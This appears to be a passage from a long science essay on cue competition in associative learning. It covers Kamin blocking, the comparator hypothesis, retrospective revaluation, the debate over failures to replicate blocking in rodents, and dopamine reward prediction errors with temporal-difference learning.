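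Mackintosh's theory has more trouble with the finding that pigeons and people respond more to a blocked cue than to the redundant cue in a relative validity experiment. *The fate of redundant cues* points out that his use of a separate error for each cue could explain this, because the blocked cue can gain strength even when the cue presented with it already predicts the outcome. But the blocked cue also appears beside a very good predictor on every trial, so attention to it should fall quickly. His theory predicts the stronger response to the blocked cue only if the animal learns enough about that cue before attention to it falls.

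## Is a blocked cue never learned about, or learned about and not acted on?

Rescorla and Wagner, Mackintosh, and Pearce and Hall all assume that an animal learns little about a blocked cue. But experimenters observe only that the animal barely responds to it. A rat might have connected the light with the shock without acting on the connection, or learned about the light at first and later revised what it had learned. It might even have worked out that the light makes no difference. If the connection exists, it could begin to affect behaviour when circumstances change, even without further pairings of light and shock.

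### Comparing a cue with its companions

In the 1980s Ralph Miller and his colleagues proposed that cues do not compete during learning at all. According to their *comparator hypothesis*, an animal connects any events that occur close together, at a speed that depends only on how noticeable they are. Competition begins when the animal meets a cue and has to respond. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, describe three connections that form when X and A come on together before a shock:

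- Link 1 connects X with the shock.
- Link 2 connects X with A.
- Link 3 connects A with the shock.

When X later comes on alone, it brings the shock to mind directly through Link 1 and indirectly by reminding the animal of A. The strength of the indirect route is Link 2 multiplied by Link 3, and the animal responds more to X when the direct route is strong relative to the indirect one.

We can quantify this by letting the strength of every link grow toward 1 at a rate of 0.2 per trial and subtracting the strength of the indirect route from that of the direct one.

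| Training | Direct route (Link 1) | Indirect route (Link 2 × Link 3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 X+ trials | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 8 AX+ trials | 0.83 | 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 16 A+ trials, then 8 AX+ trials | 0.83 | 0.83 × 0.995 = 0.83 | Less than 0.01 |

The second row is overshadowing and the third is blocking. X has the same connection with the shock in all three cases, and the animal's response differs only because of what it knows about A.

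This account can explain why the order of training matters, though the effect seems at first to be a problem for it. Kamin's rats feared the light more if the noise trials came after the compound trials than if they came before (suppression ratios of 0.25 and 0.45), although both groups had the same trials in total. Presenting A (the noise) without X (the light) should weaken the connection between them. Noise trials therefore reduce Link 2 if they follow the compound trials, but if they come first, there is no Link 2 yet to reduce.

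### Extinguishing the older cue

If the comparator hypothesis is right, it should be possible to restore fear of a blocked light by extinguishing the noise, without pairing the light with shock again. Extinction would weaken Link 3 and with it the indirect route. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, extinguishing the noise has no effect on the light, because the light is absent during extinction.

Kamin found no fear of the light after he extinguished the noise, but he had presented the noise only 12 times. *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller, 1999) was the first report that extinguishing the older cue could reverse blocking. The experiments used many more presentations and measured how much a cue interrupted rats' drinking. When A+ and AX+ trials had been mixed, 200 presentations of A alone reduced blocking. With Kamin's order of training,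 A+ before AX+, 200 were not enough, but 800 restored responding to X. Responding recovered only to the cue that had accompanied the extinguished one, so the rats had not become more fearful in general.

Overshadowing had been easier to reverse. Denniston and colleagues gave rats eight AX+ and eight BY+ trials, in which A and B were the more noticeable cues, and then presented either A or B alone 216 times. Extinguishing A increased the rats' fear of X.

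*The fate of redundant cues* points out that it is unclear why blocking should take 800 trials to reverse. One possibility is that rats stop responding to A long before they lose the connection behind the response. Rescorla's experiments showed that this connection can survive extinction. If it does so here, Link 3 would remain and continue to suppress responding to X.

Rauhut, McPhee and colleagues (2000), in *Conditioned inhibition training of the competing cue after compound conditioning*, tried a treatment that should weaken the connection more effectively. In their first experiment, 32 rats learned to fear A, a pause in a background noise. Half of them then had 12 shocked trials with A and a light, X, together, while the others received the light without A. Over the next 24 days, some of the rats in each condition learned that a tone signalled shock except when it came with A. A appeared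 65 times with the tone but no shock, and several times alone. This should have weakened or even reversed Link 3. It should also have weakened Link 2, because A kept appearing without the light.

The rats lost their fear of A, but the blocked rats showed no detectable increase in fear of the light. A second experiment gave the same result, and its control group provided evidence against the possibility that the rats responded weakly to the light only because they had seen it with A.

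Rauhut and colleagues also list several earlier studies that found no recovery, and about as many in which extinguishing A made animals respond less to X. That decrease would follow if X reminds the animal of A, A reminds it of the outcome, and this reminder adds to the response instead of reducing it. Durlach and Rescorla gave the same explanation for how a taste helps an odour. A comparator theorist therefore has to say when the indirect route reduces the response to a cue and when it increases it.

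The successful recoveries show that an animal can respond weakly to a blocked cue and still have learned something about it. But many of these results come from Miller's laboratory, and recovery does not occur reliably enough to show that blocking is generally a failure to act on what was learned.

### Can a hidden connection block another cue?

In 1996, Williams looked for the hidden connection in another way. After ordinary blocking training, he paired X and a new cue, Y, with the outcome. If X already had a strong connection with the outcome, it might be expected to block Y, but it did not. Rauhut and two colleagues repeated this finding in 1999. They also tested whether rats would come to fear a neutral cue that came just before a blocked or overshadowed one. An ordinary fear cue can produce this second-order learning, but the blocked and overshadowed cues did not.

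Denniston and colleagues replied that the comparison might prevent the animal from retrieving its memory of the shock, not just from responding. If the animal cannot retrieve a cue's connection with the shock, that cue would not influence other cues either. The reply can be tested because it leads to an unusual prediction. If the experimenter extinguishes A after the XY+ trials, the rat should be able to retrieve the connection between X and the shock, and X should then reduce responding to Y.

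They tested this with a cue, X, that A had overshadowed. At first X did not reduce responding to Y, but it did after they extinguished A. The basic Rescorla-Wagner model cannot explain why extinguishing A would affect Y, because in that model a cue's strength changes only when the cue is present. Some newer theories let an absent cue's strength change if a cue it once accompanied is present, but Y had never accompanied A. This is some of the best evidence for the comparator hypothesis, but it concerns overshadowing, and the experiments in which responding to a blocked cue did not recover still need an explanation.

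### Changing what was learned about an absent cue

Suppose a man gets a stomach ache after eating fish and rice, and later gets one after eating fish alone. He may become less suspicious of the rice, even though he has not eaten it again. In experiments, AX+ trials followed by A+ trials can reduce the response to X in the same way. Psychologists call this *backward blocking*, and David Shanks reported it in people in 1985. Backward blocking and recovery through extinction are both forms of *retrospective revaluation*, a change in the response to one cue after new experience with another cue that was presented with it.

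The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce either effect, because an absent cue has a learning rate of zero. In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman gave an absent cue a negative learning rate when its companion is present. Suppose A and X each have a strength of 0.5 after AX+ training, and X's learning rate while absent is −0.1. On an A+ trial the error is 0.5, so X loses 0.05. If no outcome follows A, the error is −0.5 and X gains 0.05.

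In 1996 Anthony Dickinson and Burke used a theory of memory to make a similar prediction about extinction. In their theory, when A appears without the outcome, it reminds the animal of both X and the outcome, and having both in memory at once strengthens the connection between them.

Both revisions keep the older theories' claim that blocking is a failure of learning, but add that the animal can learn about the blocked cue later. They also predict that Rauhut and colleagues' inhibition training would work especially well. If A and the tone each predict the whole shock, presenting them together without it produces an error of −2 instead of −1, and X should gain twice as much. The rats' fear of the light did not increase as either revision predicted.

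### Keeping track of what is uncertain

Van Hamme and Wasserman added the negative learning rate as an assumption. Dayan and Kakade (2001), in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, derived the same kind of learning from statistics, using an extension of the *Kalman filter*. In their model, the learner treats the strengths of the cues as unknown. It keeps a best estimate of each strength, a measure of its uncertainty, and a record of how the uncertainties are related.

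After AX+ trials, the learner has good evidence about the combined strength of A and X but little about how much each contributes. If A turns out to be stronger than the learner thought, X must be weaker. The two strengths are therefore negatively correlated in the learner's beliefs, so new evidence about A also changes the estimate for X.

*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* gives the equations. The prediction error is the same as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, but a quantity called the *Kalman gain* replaces the fixed learning rate:

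change in the estimate for a cue = gain × prediction error

gain = covariance of the cue's strength with the total prediction ÷ (variance of the total prediction + variance of random noise in the outcome)

Variance measures how uncertain the learner is about a quantity. Covariance is positive if two uncertain quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

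Suppose the learner starts with estimates of 0 for both cues, a variance of 1 for each and no covariance between them. The noise variance is 0.5 and the outcome is 1. On the first AX+ trial, each cue has a gain of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4, so both estimates rise to 0.4. The variances fall to 0.6 and the covariance becomes −0.4.

If A then appears alone, its gain is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55, while X's is −0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about −0.36. The negative learning rate for an absent cue now follows from the learner's uncertainty.

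| Trials | Estimate for A | Estimate for X |
|---|---|---|
| AX+ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AX+, then A+ | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| AX+, then A– | 0.18 | 0.55 |

With these settings the order of the trials makes no difference, so a learner that receives A+ before AX+ also ends with 0.18 for X. Kamin's rats were clearly sensitive to the order. The model becomes sensitive to it too if we assume that the true strengths drift over time, which makes old evidence less informative. If each strength gains a variance of 0.5 between trials, X ends at 0.18 when A+ comes first and at 0.25 when AX+ comes first. Backward blocking is then weaker than forward blocking, which is consistent with Kamin's result.

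The filter does not explain why revaluation is so much harder to find in animals than in people. *The Redundancy Effect in Human Causal Learning* (Zaksaite and Jones, 2017) describes a suggestion by Miller and Helena Matute that a cue for something important, such as food or shock, becomes important itself. New information about the cue it was trained with may then do little to reduce the animal's response. People in a typical experiment judge the causes of imaginary illnesses, so their cues don't become important in this way. This might explain why backward blocking is difficult to find in animals, but it also makes the comparator hypothesis harder to test with them.

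### Do people and rats reason about causes?

Reasoning might lead a person to the same result as blocking. If two foods both cause an allergic reaction, eating them together should cause a stronger one. So if fish alone and fish with rice cause the same reaction, the rice is probably harmless. This argument requires the person to believe that the effects of causes add up. The reaction to fish alone must also be weak enough that a second cause could visibly strengthen it.

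Experiments with people support both conditions. Blocking is strong if people learn that two other foods cause a worse reaction together than separately, and weak or absent if they learn that the two foods together cause only the usual reaction. It makes little difference whether they learn this before or after the blocking trials. Blocking is also weaker when the reaction is already as severe as the scale allows. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) adds that giving people a demanding second task reduces blocking, which suggests that at least some blocking takes effort.

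*Reasoning Rats* (Beckers, Miller and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the same conditions matter to rats. Each of its three experiments used 72 rats in six groups, and compared rats that received A+ before AX+ with rats first trained with a different cue, B.

In the first experiment, some rats first learned that two other cues, C and D, each signalled a shock, and that C and D together signalled the same shock. The comparison rats received the same number of shocks but could not learn how two effects combine. The second experiment used a stronger shock after C and D together. In the third, the rats received shocks of two strengths without any cues, then had blocking training with either the stronger or the weaker shock.

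The table gives the amount of blocking as the difference between the blocked and control groups in standard deviations. Zero means no blocking.

| Experience before blocking training | A+ trials | AX+ trials | Amount of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and CD all signal the same shock | 12 | 4 | −0.07 |
| C, D and E each signal the same shock | 12 | 4 | 1.53 |
| C and DE signal the same shock | 12 | 4 | 2.48 |
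| CD signals a stronger shock than C or D | 4 | 8 | 0.83 |
| E signals a stronger shock than C or D | 4 | 8 | 0.10 |
| DE signals a stronger shock than C | 4 | 8 | 0.93 |
| Two shock strengths, blocking training with the stronger | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Two shock strengths, blocking training with the weaker (two pairs of groups) | 4 | 4 | 1.39 and 1.38 |

Blocking disappeared when rats learned that effects do not add up, but it did not reliably increase when they learned the opposite, since the differences between the conditions in the second experiment were not significant. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may expect effects to add up from the start, so confirming this would change little. In the third experiment, blocking disappeared if the shock was the strongest the rats had felt, as the reasoning account predicts. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts more blocking with a stronger shock,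 because the rats learn more about A before X appears.

The first result has an associative explanation, which Evan Livesey and Robert Boakes proposed for people. Someone who learns that CD has the same effect as C or D alone may start to treat every compound as a separate cue. AX would then be a different cue from A, so training with A would not affect it.

Beckers and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. In people, the information about C and D also works after the blocking trials, when it is too late to change how they perceived AX. Rats that treated AX as a separate cue should have feared X alone less, but the control rats with this experience feared X as much as the other controls. The third experiment used no cues before blocking training, so nothing could have taught the rats to treat compounds differently.

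Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either. The comparison rats in the first experiment had received only one strength of shock, so it was the strongest they knew. They had no valid grounds for ruling out X, yet they showed the strongest blocking in the study. Kamin's standard group was in the same position. Beckers and colleagues accept that blocking can occur without a valid inference, and they do not rule out an associative model that could explain all their results.

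Beliefs might also affect learning by changing the prediction error. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* suggests that a person who sees a new cue beside an old one may doubt that the usual outcome will follow. The outcome would then be more surprising, so the person could learn something about the new cue by the ordinary learning rule.

*Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition* describes an experiment by Vadillo and Matute in which people under time pressure rated the cue that should have been blocked as a more likely cause than the control cues. If blocking in people depended entirely on effort, time pressure should have removed it without reversing it. Summed-error models do not predict the reversal either, and it is hard to see what valid inference would lead to it. It might reflect a simpler process in which people rate a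 cue highly because it appeared with a known cause.

### Why do animals respond more to a blocked cue than the model predicts?

A more recent finding also suggests that animals learn something about a blocked cue. In three experiments reported in *The fate of redundant cues during blocking and a simple discrimination*, Pearce, Dopson and colleagues (2012) found that animals responded more to a blocked cue (X in A+ and AX+ trials) than to the common cue in a simple discrimination (Y in BY+ and CY– trials). This *redundancy effect* also occurs in people.

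The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts the opposite. A+ trials bring A's strength to 1, and on AX+ trials the strengths of A and X must also add up to 1, so X ends at 0. Y is in the same position as the common cue in the relative validity experiment, so it ends at 1/3 if the cues are equally salient.

Y had appeared twice as often as X in some of the earlier work, so the animals might have grown used to Y. Peter Jones and Pearce presented X and Y equally often in an experiment with rats and sugar water, reported in *The fate of redundant cues*. The rats still responded more to X overall, although the difference appeared in only one of the two tests.

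The Rescorla-Wagner model can briefly give X the advantage if the animal has not finished learning about A and learns faster from trials without the outcome than from trials with it. But these rats had 360 trials with A, which should have been enough to finish learning about it. The model can also explain the relative validity effect only if animals learn faster from trials with the outcome. Jones and Pearce then found both effects in a second experiment with 48 rats under closely matched conditions, so no choice of learning rates lets the model explain the results.

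The comparator hypothesis seemed to offer a better explanation. The outcome always follows X but follows Y only half the time, so X should have the stronger direct connection to the outcome. A and B are both good predictors, so the comparison should reduce responding to X and Y by similar amounts. The hypothesis would also explain why rats respond more to B than to X. The outcome always follows both B and X, but B is presented with the weak predictor Y, while X is presented with the good predictor A.

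Jones and Pearce tested this by reversing the companions' relative strengths. They gave the rats A– and Y+ trials, after which the rats responded more to Y than to A. B now had the stronger companion, so the rats should have responded more to X than to B, but they still responded more to B. This evidence is not decisive because the rats had only 56 trials with A alone, far fewer than the 800 that Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller needed. Miller and Matute's argument could also explain why Y+ trials did not weaken a response to B that the rats had learned with food.

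Zaksaite and Jones repeated the test with students who judged which foods gave a patient stomach ache, where revaluation should be easier to find. By the end of training on the new relations, the 46 students in the analysis made 98% of their predictions correctly. They still rated B above X, and their rating of X did not change even though A no longer predicted stomach ache. Their rating of B fell, as the comparator hypothesis predicts, but their rating of C rose when it should have fallen too. Zaksaite and Jones suspect that the students had become less certain about everything they had learned earlier. At least for people, this is stronger evidence against the comparator explanation than the rat experiment provided.

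People might instead give X a middling rating because they cannot tell whether it is a cause. A always produces stomach ache, so X has no chance to show an effect of its own. Y has appeared without stomach ache, which gives people a reason to rate it low. Patricia Cheng's 1997 theory of causal judgment, which Beckers and colleagues describe, makes the problem with X precise:

causal power of X = (chance of the outcome with A and X − chance with A alone) ÷ (1 − chance with A alone)

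For X this is (1 − 1) ÷ (1 − 1), or 0 ÷ 0, which has no definite value.

A 2013 experiment by Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce can be used to test this idea. They added a cue, D, that produced stomach ache half the time, whether or not another cue, Z, accompanied it. Z's causal power is (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or zero, so anyone reasoning this way should confidently rule Z out. But participants rated Z about as high as X and higher than Y. This counts against uncertainty as the main explanation, unless participants were too unsure of the percentages to rule Z out. It also shows that Y was not rated low simply because the outcome followed it only half the time, since the same was true of Z.

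Pearce and colleagues suggested that animals either store a memory of every trial or learn about each cue from its own error. Separate errors alone would not produce blocking, so something else, such as a loss of attention, would have to limit learning about the blocked cue. Dopson, Esber and Pearce found that after training on an AX+, BX– problem, animals learned less readily about X, the common cue, than about A. After blocking, however, Jones and Haselgrove found that rats learned more readily about the blocked cue than about A. A blocked cue may therefore keep more of the animal's attention than a cue that appears both with and without the outcome. Le Pelley's hybrid model includes changes in attention, but it also uses the summed error, so it still predicts that the blocked cue will be weaker.

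## How reliable is blocking, and when does it fail?

Psychologists often judge a theory of learning by whether it can explain blocking. The effect seemed well established, since researchers had reported it in rats, rabbits, snails, honeybees and people. In 2016, however, a group of researchers described fifteen experiments with rats and mice in which they looked for blocking and failed to find it.

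### Fifteen experiments without blocking

The group included Tom Beckers of KU Leuven in Belgium, who had earlier found blocking in the *Reasoning Rats* experiments. He and his colleagues wanted a dependable procedure for studying how blocking works in rodents. They modelled their experiments on published ones and expected little difficulty. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports every animal blocking study that Beckers had run or supervised since 2004, except two early ones. Those two had also failed, and the group left them out because they could not recover crucial details.

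| Experiments | Animals | What the researchers measured | Animals per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mice | Fear, from interrupted nose-poking for food | 10 to 12 |
| 5–6 | Rats | Fear, from interrupted lever-pressing for sugar water | 12 |
| 7–10 | Rats | Fear, from interrupted lever-pressing for water | 4 |
| 11–14 | Rats | Expectation of food, from head entries into the food tray | 6 or 12 |
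| 15 | Rats | Expectation of food, from head entries into the food tray | 30 |

In each experiment, the blocked group received A+ trials and then AX+ trials, while the control group received B+ and then AX+. Three other kinds of control can make blocking look stronger than it is. Kamin's main control group had no first phase, so it received fewer shocks. Other researchers, including Azorlosa and Cicala, gave their control animals the missing shocks without a signal, but those animals may come to fear the chamber, which can increase their response to X. In the third kind, the animals first receive A without the outcome. This can weaken A's ability to overshadow X, so they learn more about X than they normally would. The B+ control avoids these problems because both groups receive the same number of signalled outcomes and A is still new to the control animals when X appears.

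None of the fifteen experiments produced a significant blocking effect. Two came close, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated those two experiments with similar procedures.

The last experiment was a preregistered replication, as exact as possible, of a 2008 report of successful blocking. It used 60 rats, which gave a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The blocked rats received 150 pairings of one sound with food, then 50 pairings in which a light accompanied the sound. The control rats started with a different sound. The two groups did not differ at test, but neither responded much to the light. Blocking cannot reduce a response that the control animals do not show, a problem known as a *floor effect*. The rats were able to learn about the light, since they began to respond to it when the researchers later paired it with food on its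 own. The sound had probably overshadowed the light in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that a close copy of a published procedure may not reproduce the published result, but it provides little evidence about whether blocking itself is reliable.

Maes and colleagues combined all fifteen results in a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. Without the three experiments that had floor effects, the ratio was about six. In several others, X almost completely stopped the animals in both groups, so even a partly blocked cue might have been frightening enough to hide a difference between the groups. Leaving those out as well reduced the ratio to five.

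The researchers do not doubt that blocking exists. When they added eleven successful comparisons from two earlier reports that Beckers had worked on, the Bayes factor favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. This larger set is unusually informative because it includes nearly everything they had tried, whether or not it worked. They suspect that other laboratories have also failed to find blocking without publishing the results, since a failure to find a textbook effect can easily look like a mistake.

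That suspicion weakens their argument that their groups were large enough to detect blocking, because they based the calculation on the effect sizes in similar published studies. If journals mostly publish the experiments with the largest effects, the true effect is smaller and harder to detect. With four rats per group, an experiment has a 70% chance of detecting blocking only if the groups differ by about 1.7 standard deviations. The difference in the 2008 experiment was 0.81 standard deviations, which groups of four would have only about a 25% chance of detecting.

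### Is a compound the sum of its parts?

Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, argued that most of these results were to be expected. In ten experiments (numbers 5 to 14), A and X were both sounds, and he thought newer theories predicted little blocking with such similar cues. Three of the remaining five had floor effects. That left two experiments with mice, and given how many studies have found blocking, two failures could easily be due to chance.

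His argument about the ten experiments depends on how an animal perceives a compound. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a compound is the sum of its parts, so a rat that has learned to fear a noise expects just as much shock when a light comes on with it. Psychologists call this *elemental* processing. In 1987 John Pearce proposed *configural* processing, in which animals instead learn about the compound as a whole. The noise and light together are then partly new to the rat, and only some of its fear of the noise carries over.

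In Pearce's model, if two cues are equally noticeable, half of what an animal learns about either cue carries over to the compound of both, and half of what it learns about the compound carries over to each cue. Suppose A already predicts the outcome with a full strength of 1. When X is added, the animal expects only 0.5, so the compound gains another 0.5. Half of this gain, or 0.25, carries over to X when it appears alone. In a control animal, the compound gains the full 1 and X receives 0.5. The table shows what happens if less carries over.

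| Share that carries over | Strength of X in blocked animals | Strength of X in control animals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One quarter | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several later theories assume that the more similar cues are, the more animals process them configurally, as a single whole rather than as separate parts. As evidence, Soto cites a 1994 study of rabbits by Kehoe and three colleagues. After learning about two cues separately, the rabbits responded more strongly to both together than to either alone, but only if the cues belonged to different senses. In simulations Soto published in 2014, before the dispute began, three models predicted weaker blocking with more similar cues. He knew of no direct test of this prediction.

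### Does it matter if both cues are sounds?

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018), in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, replied that the three models predict no blocking at all only if configural processing is extreme, and that the models don't specify when that happens. Several laboratories, and Beckers himself, had found blocking with two cues of the same sense. Animals also sometimes respond more to two such cues together than to either alone. In a 1995 study by Aydin and Pearce, this happened with two visual cues when they lasted 30 seconds but not when they lasted 10.

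The rats' behaviour did not fit the explanation well either. If little of A's strength carried over to AX, the rats should have responded less when X was added to A. The researchers had training records for five of the ten experiments that used two sounds, and responding did not drop significantly in any of the five. Two of Soto's three models also predict weak responding to X in both groups, as in the lower rows of the table, but both groups responded strongly in all ten experiments.

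Soto's own model does predict strong responding in both groups. An animal in this model treats A, X and AX as signs of a single hidden cause, so anything it learns about one applies to the others. But the model therefore also predicts that two sounds should not overshadow each other, and other experiments have shown that they can.

In their reply, Maes and colleagues make a good case against configural processing as the main explanation. They are less convincing about a simpler possibility that Soto also raised, that a rat afraid of one sound may be somewhat afraid of any sound. If so, X would frighten the blocked rats even if they had learned nothing about it directly. Maes and colleagues answered that rats can distinguish a familiar clicker from a new tone, and that the similarity of the cues seems to matter little for blocking in honeybees. But they knew of no study that had tested whether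 similarity affects blocking in rodents.

Seraganian (2022) agreed with Soto in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. He noted that the rats in the clicker study still generalised a good deal from one sound to the other. Kamin had chosen a noise and a light that rats learned about at similar speeds, and learning about one did not change how quickly they learned about the other. Many of the cues in the fifteen experiments lacked one or both of these properties. Even a light and a tone may have seemed alike to the mice if the light flashed and the tone pulsed. Seraganian had trained dogs to lift a paw to a pulsing tone but not to a steady one, and they immediately responded to a pulsing light but not to a steady one.

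Seraganian also objected that Maes and colleagues averaged the animals' responses over several test trials. Kamin used only the first trial, before further presentations without shock could make the groups more alike. This concern is reasonable and should be easy to check, because the data for individual trials are public, but Seraganian does not report checking it.

His charge that the researchers attacked a straw man goes too far. They had said that blocking was real, and their procedures were much like those in other studies that had reported it. If these procedures differ too much from Kamin's for a failure to count against blocking, successes with them should not be treated as evidence for it either.

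The two sides agree on much. Soto accepts that blocking depends on the details of the procedure. Maes and colleagues accept that three of their experiments had floor effects and that differences in salience might explain some of the failures to find blocking. Seraganian acknowledges that blocking can occur between cues of the same sense, since both a visual cue and a sound blocked learning about colours in his own pigeon experiment.

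### Conditions that weaken competition

A weak cue does not easily block a strong one. Soto cites a 1982 study by LoLordo, Jacobs and Foree, which found that a light barely blocked a tone in fear conditioning. This might explain the results of the two mouse experiments without floor effects, in which the blocking cue (A) was a light and X was a tone. Making A stronger does not fully solve the problem, because A may then overshadow X in the control group as well. This probably happened in the replication with 60 rats.

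Blocking may also require much more training with A than the animal's behaviour suggests. In *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016) gave mice either 80 or 200 pairings of a light with food before adding a noise. Both groups came to respond equally to the light, but the light blocked learning about the noise only in the mice given 200 pairings. When the researchers reversed the cues, the noise blocked learning about the light after either amount of training. Each group had 16 mice.

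The response to the light had levelled off while the mice were still learning about it, so the food may still have produced a small prediction error in the mice given 80 pairings. This matters for the fifteen failures because Maes and colleagues checked that responding to the first cue had levelled off and took this as a sign that the animals had fully learned about it. Their fear experiments with rats used only 12 trials with A. But Beckers found strong blocking with the same number of trials in *Reasoning Rats*, so too little training is unlikely to explain all the failures.

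Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that in experiments on rats' licking, overshadowing grew weaker with many training trials, long cues or short gaps between trials. The Rescorla-Wagner model does not predict the effect of extra training, because in the model competing cues keep their shares of associative strength as training continues.

*Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events* reports that closely spaced trials also weaken overexpectation in rodents. In one of the paper's experiments, overshadowing did not appear when three seconds separated the signal from the outcome. But in *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*, where people saw trials in quick succession, a longer gap between trials seemed to weaken overshadowing rather than strengthen it.

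Competition between landmarks may depend on where they are. Deery and Commins (2025), in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, asked 60 adults to find a hidden target in a virtual circular pool. The blocked group had eight trials with a bright light on the north wall, then eight more with a green square added on the east wall. The target was in the north-east, equally far from both landmarks. One control group had only the trials with both landmarks, and the other began with a different landmark on the north wall.

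The blocked group spent 54% of the test in the correct quarter of the pool with only the green square to guide them. The control groups spent 59% and 46% there, and these differences were not significant. Chance would give about 25%. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a landmark near the target had overshadowed one farther away. The researchers suggest that people combine equally distant landmarks into a mental map, but that a nearer landmark competes with the others.

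This result has other explanations. A 1999 study by Hamilton and Sutherland did find blocking in a virtual pool, but its participants had 20 trials with four landmarks before four more appeared. The people in the newer study might also have learned where the square was relative to the light and worked out the target's position from that. They could then use the square to find the target even if they had never connected the two directly.

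### Apparent blocking of a cue that was never trained

An experiment can seem to show blocking even when X was not part of the training. Blaser, Couvillon and Bitterman found this in honeybees and called it *pseudoblocking*. They compared bees that always received food with cue A and bees that received food without A for part of their training. When they tested both groups with X, which was new to all the bees, those that had always received food with A responded less to X. If ordinary blocking experiments had the same problem, the difference between the groups might not depend on what the animals learned about X on AX+ trials.

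Guez and Miller (2008), in *Blocking and pseudoblocking*, looked for pseudoblocking in rats. With a control procedure similar to their usual one, they found ordinary blocking but no pseudoblocking. They could produce pseudoblocking only by adding a distinct cue to serve as the feeder had for the bees. They attribute the bees' pseudoblocking to overshadowing, because the feeder was itself a cue for food and A competed with it. Bees that received food without A could learn more about the feeder, so they presumably responded more when they met X there. This explanation does not apply to the usual blocking experiment.

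A similar test supports the B+ control. In the 2008 study that Maes and colleagues tried to replicate, some rats received only A+ trials, while others received B+ trials and then A+ trials. The two groups responded equally to X, which neither had encountered before. Switching from B to A therefore does not by itself create the appearance of blocking.

### How much depends on blocking?

Soto points out that the Rescorla-Wagner model and similar theories never depended on blocking alone. Relative validity, overexpectation and Rescorla's 1968 study of tones and shocks also support them. These experiments use different designs and control groups, so a flaw in the usual blocking comparison would not undermine them all. Publication bias may have made some of them look more reliable than they are, but it is unlikely to explain such a varied set of results.

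The strength of cue competition is hard to predict. Animals respond more to a blocked cue than the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts, and a taste sometimes increases learning about an odour instead of reducing it. In a new situation, it is therefore safer to predict that an established cue will reduce learning about an added cue than to predict that it will prevent that learning entirely. Even the weaker prediction is most reliable when the first cue is easy to notice, the animal has had long training with it, and the added cue is clearly different from the first.

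## Does the brain compute the error that makes cues compete?

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone why a blocked cue has so little effect. Brain recordings can show whether a signal like the summed error occurs when the outcome arrives, and experimenters can change that signal to see what the animal then learns. The answer matters for a brain-like AGI because, by definition, it would learn on the same principles.

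The main candidate for the error signal is dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release in many other parts of the brain. Most of these neurons fire a burst when something unexpectedly good happens. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, the burst lasts only one or two tenths of a second. Many neuroscientists think it carries a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

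### From the reward to the cue

The idea became influential through *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). In monkeys, dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice arrived without warning. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal level when the juice was due. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved like this.

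The Rescorla-Wagner equation explains why the burst at the juice disappears, but it has only one error per trial and cannot explain the new burst at the cue. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s, calculates an error at every moment. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* gives the equation:

error = reward + V(t + 1) − V(t)

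V(t) is the reward the learner expects from time t onward. If nothing surprising happens, each prediction equals the reward that has just arrived plus the next prediction, and the error is zero. Most versions also give less weight to later rewards, but we can ignore that here.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a tone replaces it, and juice worth 1 follows the tone. Each error changes the value of whatever came just before it, at a learning rate of 0.5.

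| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | V of the light afterwards | V of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial only the juice is surprising, so only the tone gains value. On the second trial the tone already has a value of 0.5, so the error when it starts is 0 + 0.5 − 0, or 0.5, and the light gains half of that. The error moves earlier trial by trial until it occurs only at the light, which nothing predicts. If the juice is then missing, the error is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1, which corresponds to the drop in firing.

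The usual version adds up the values of cues that appear together, as the Rescorla-Wagner model does, so it explains blocking in the same way. But the adding is a separate assumption. A learner that stored one value for each whole situation would treat AX as new, so the juice would be a complete surprise.

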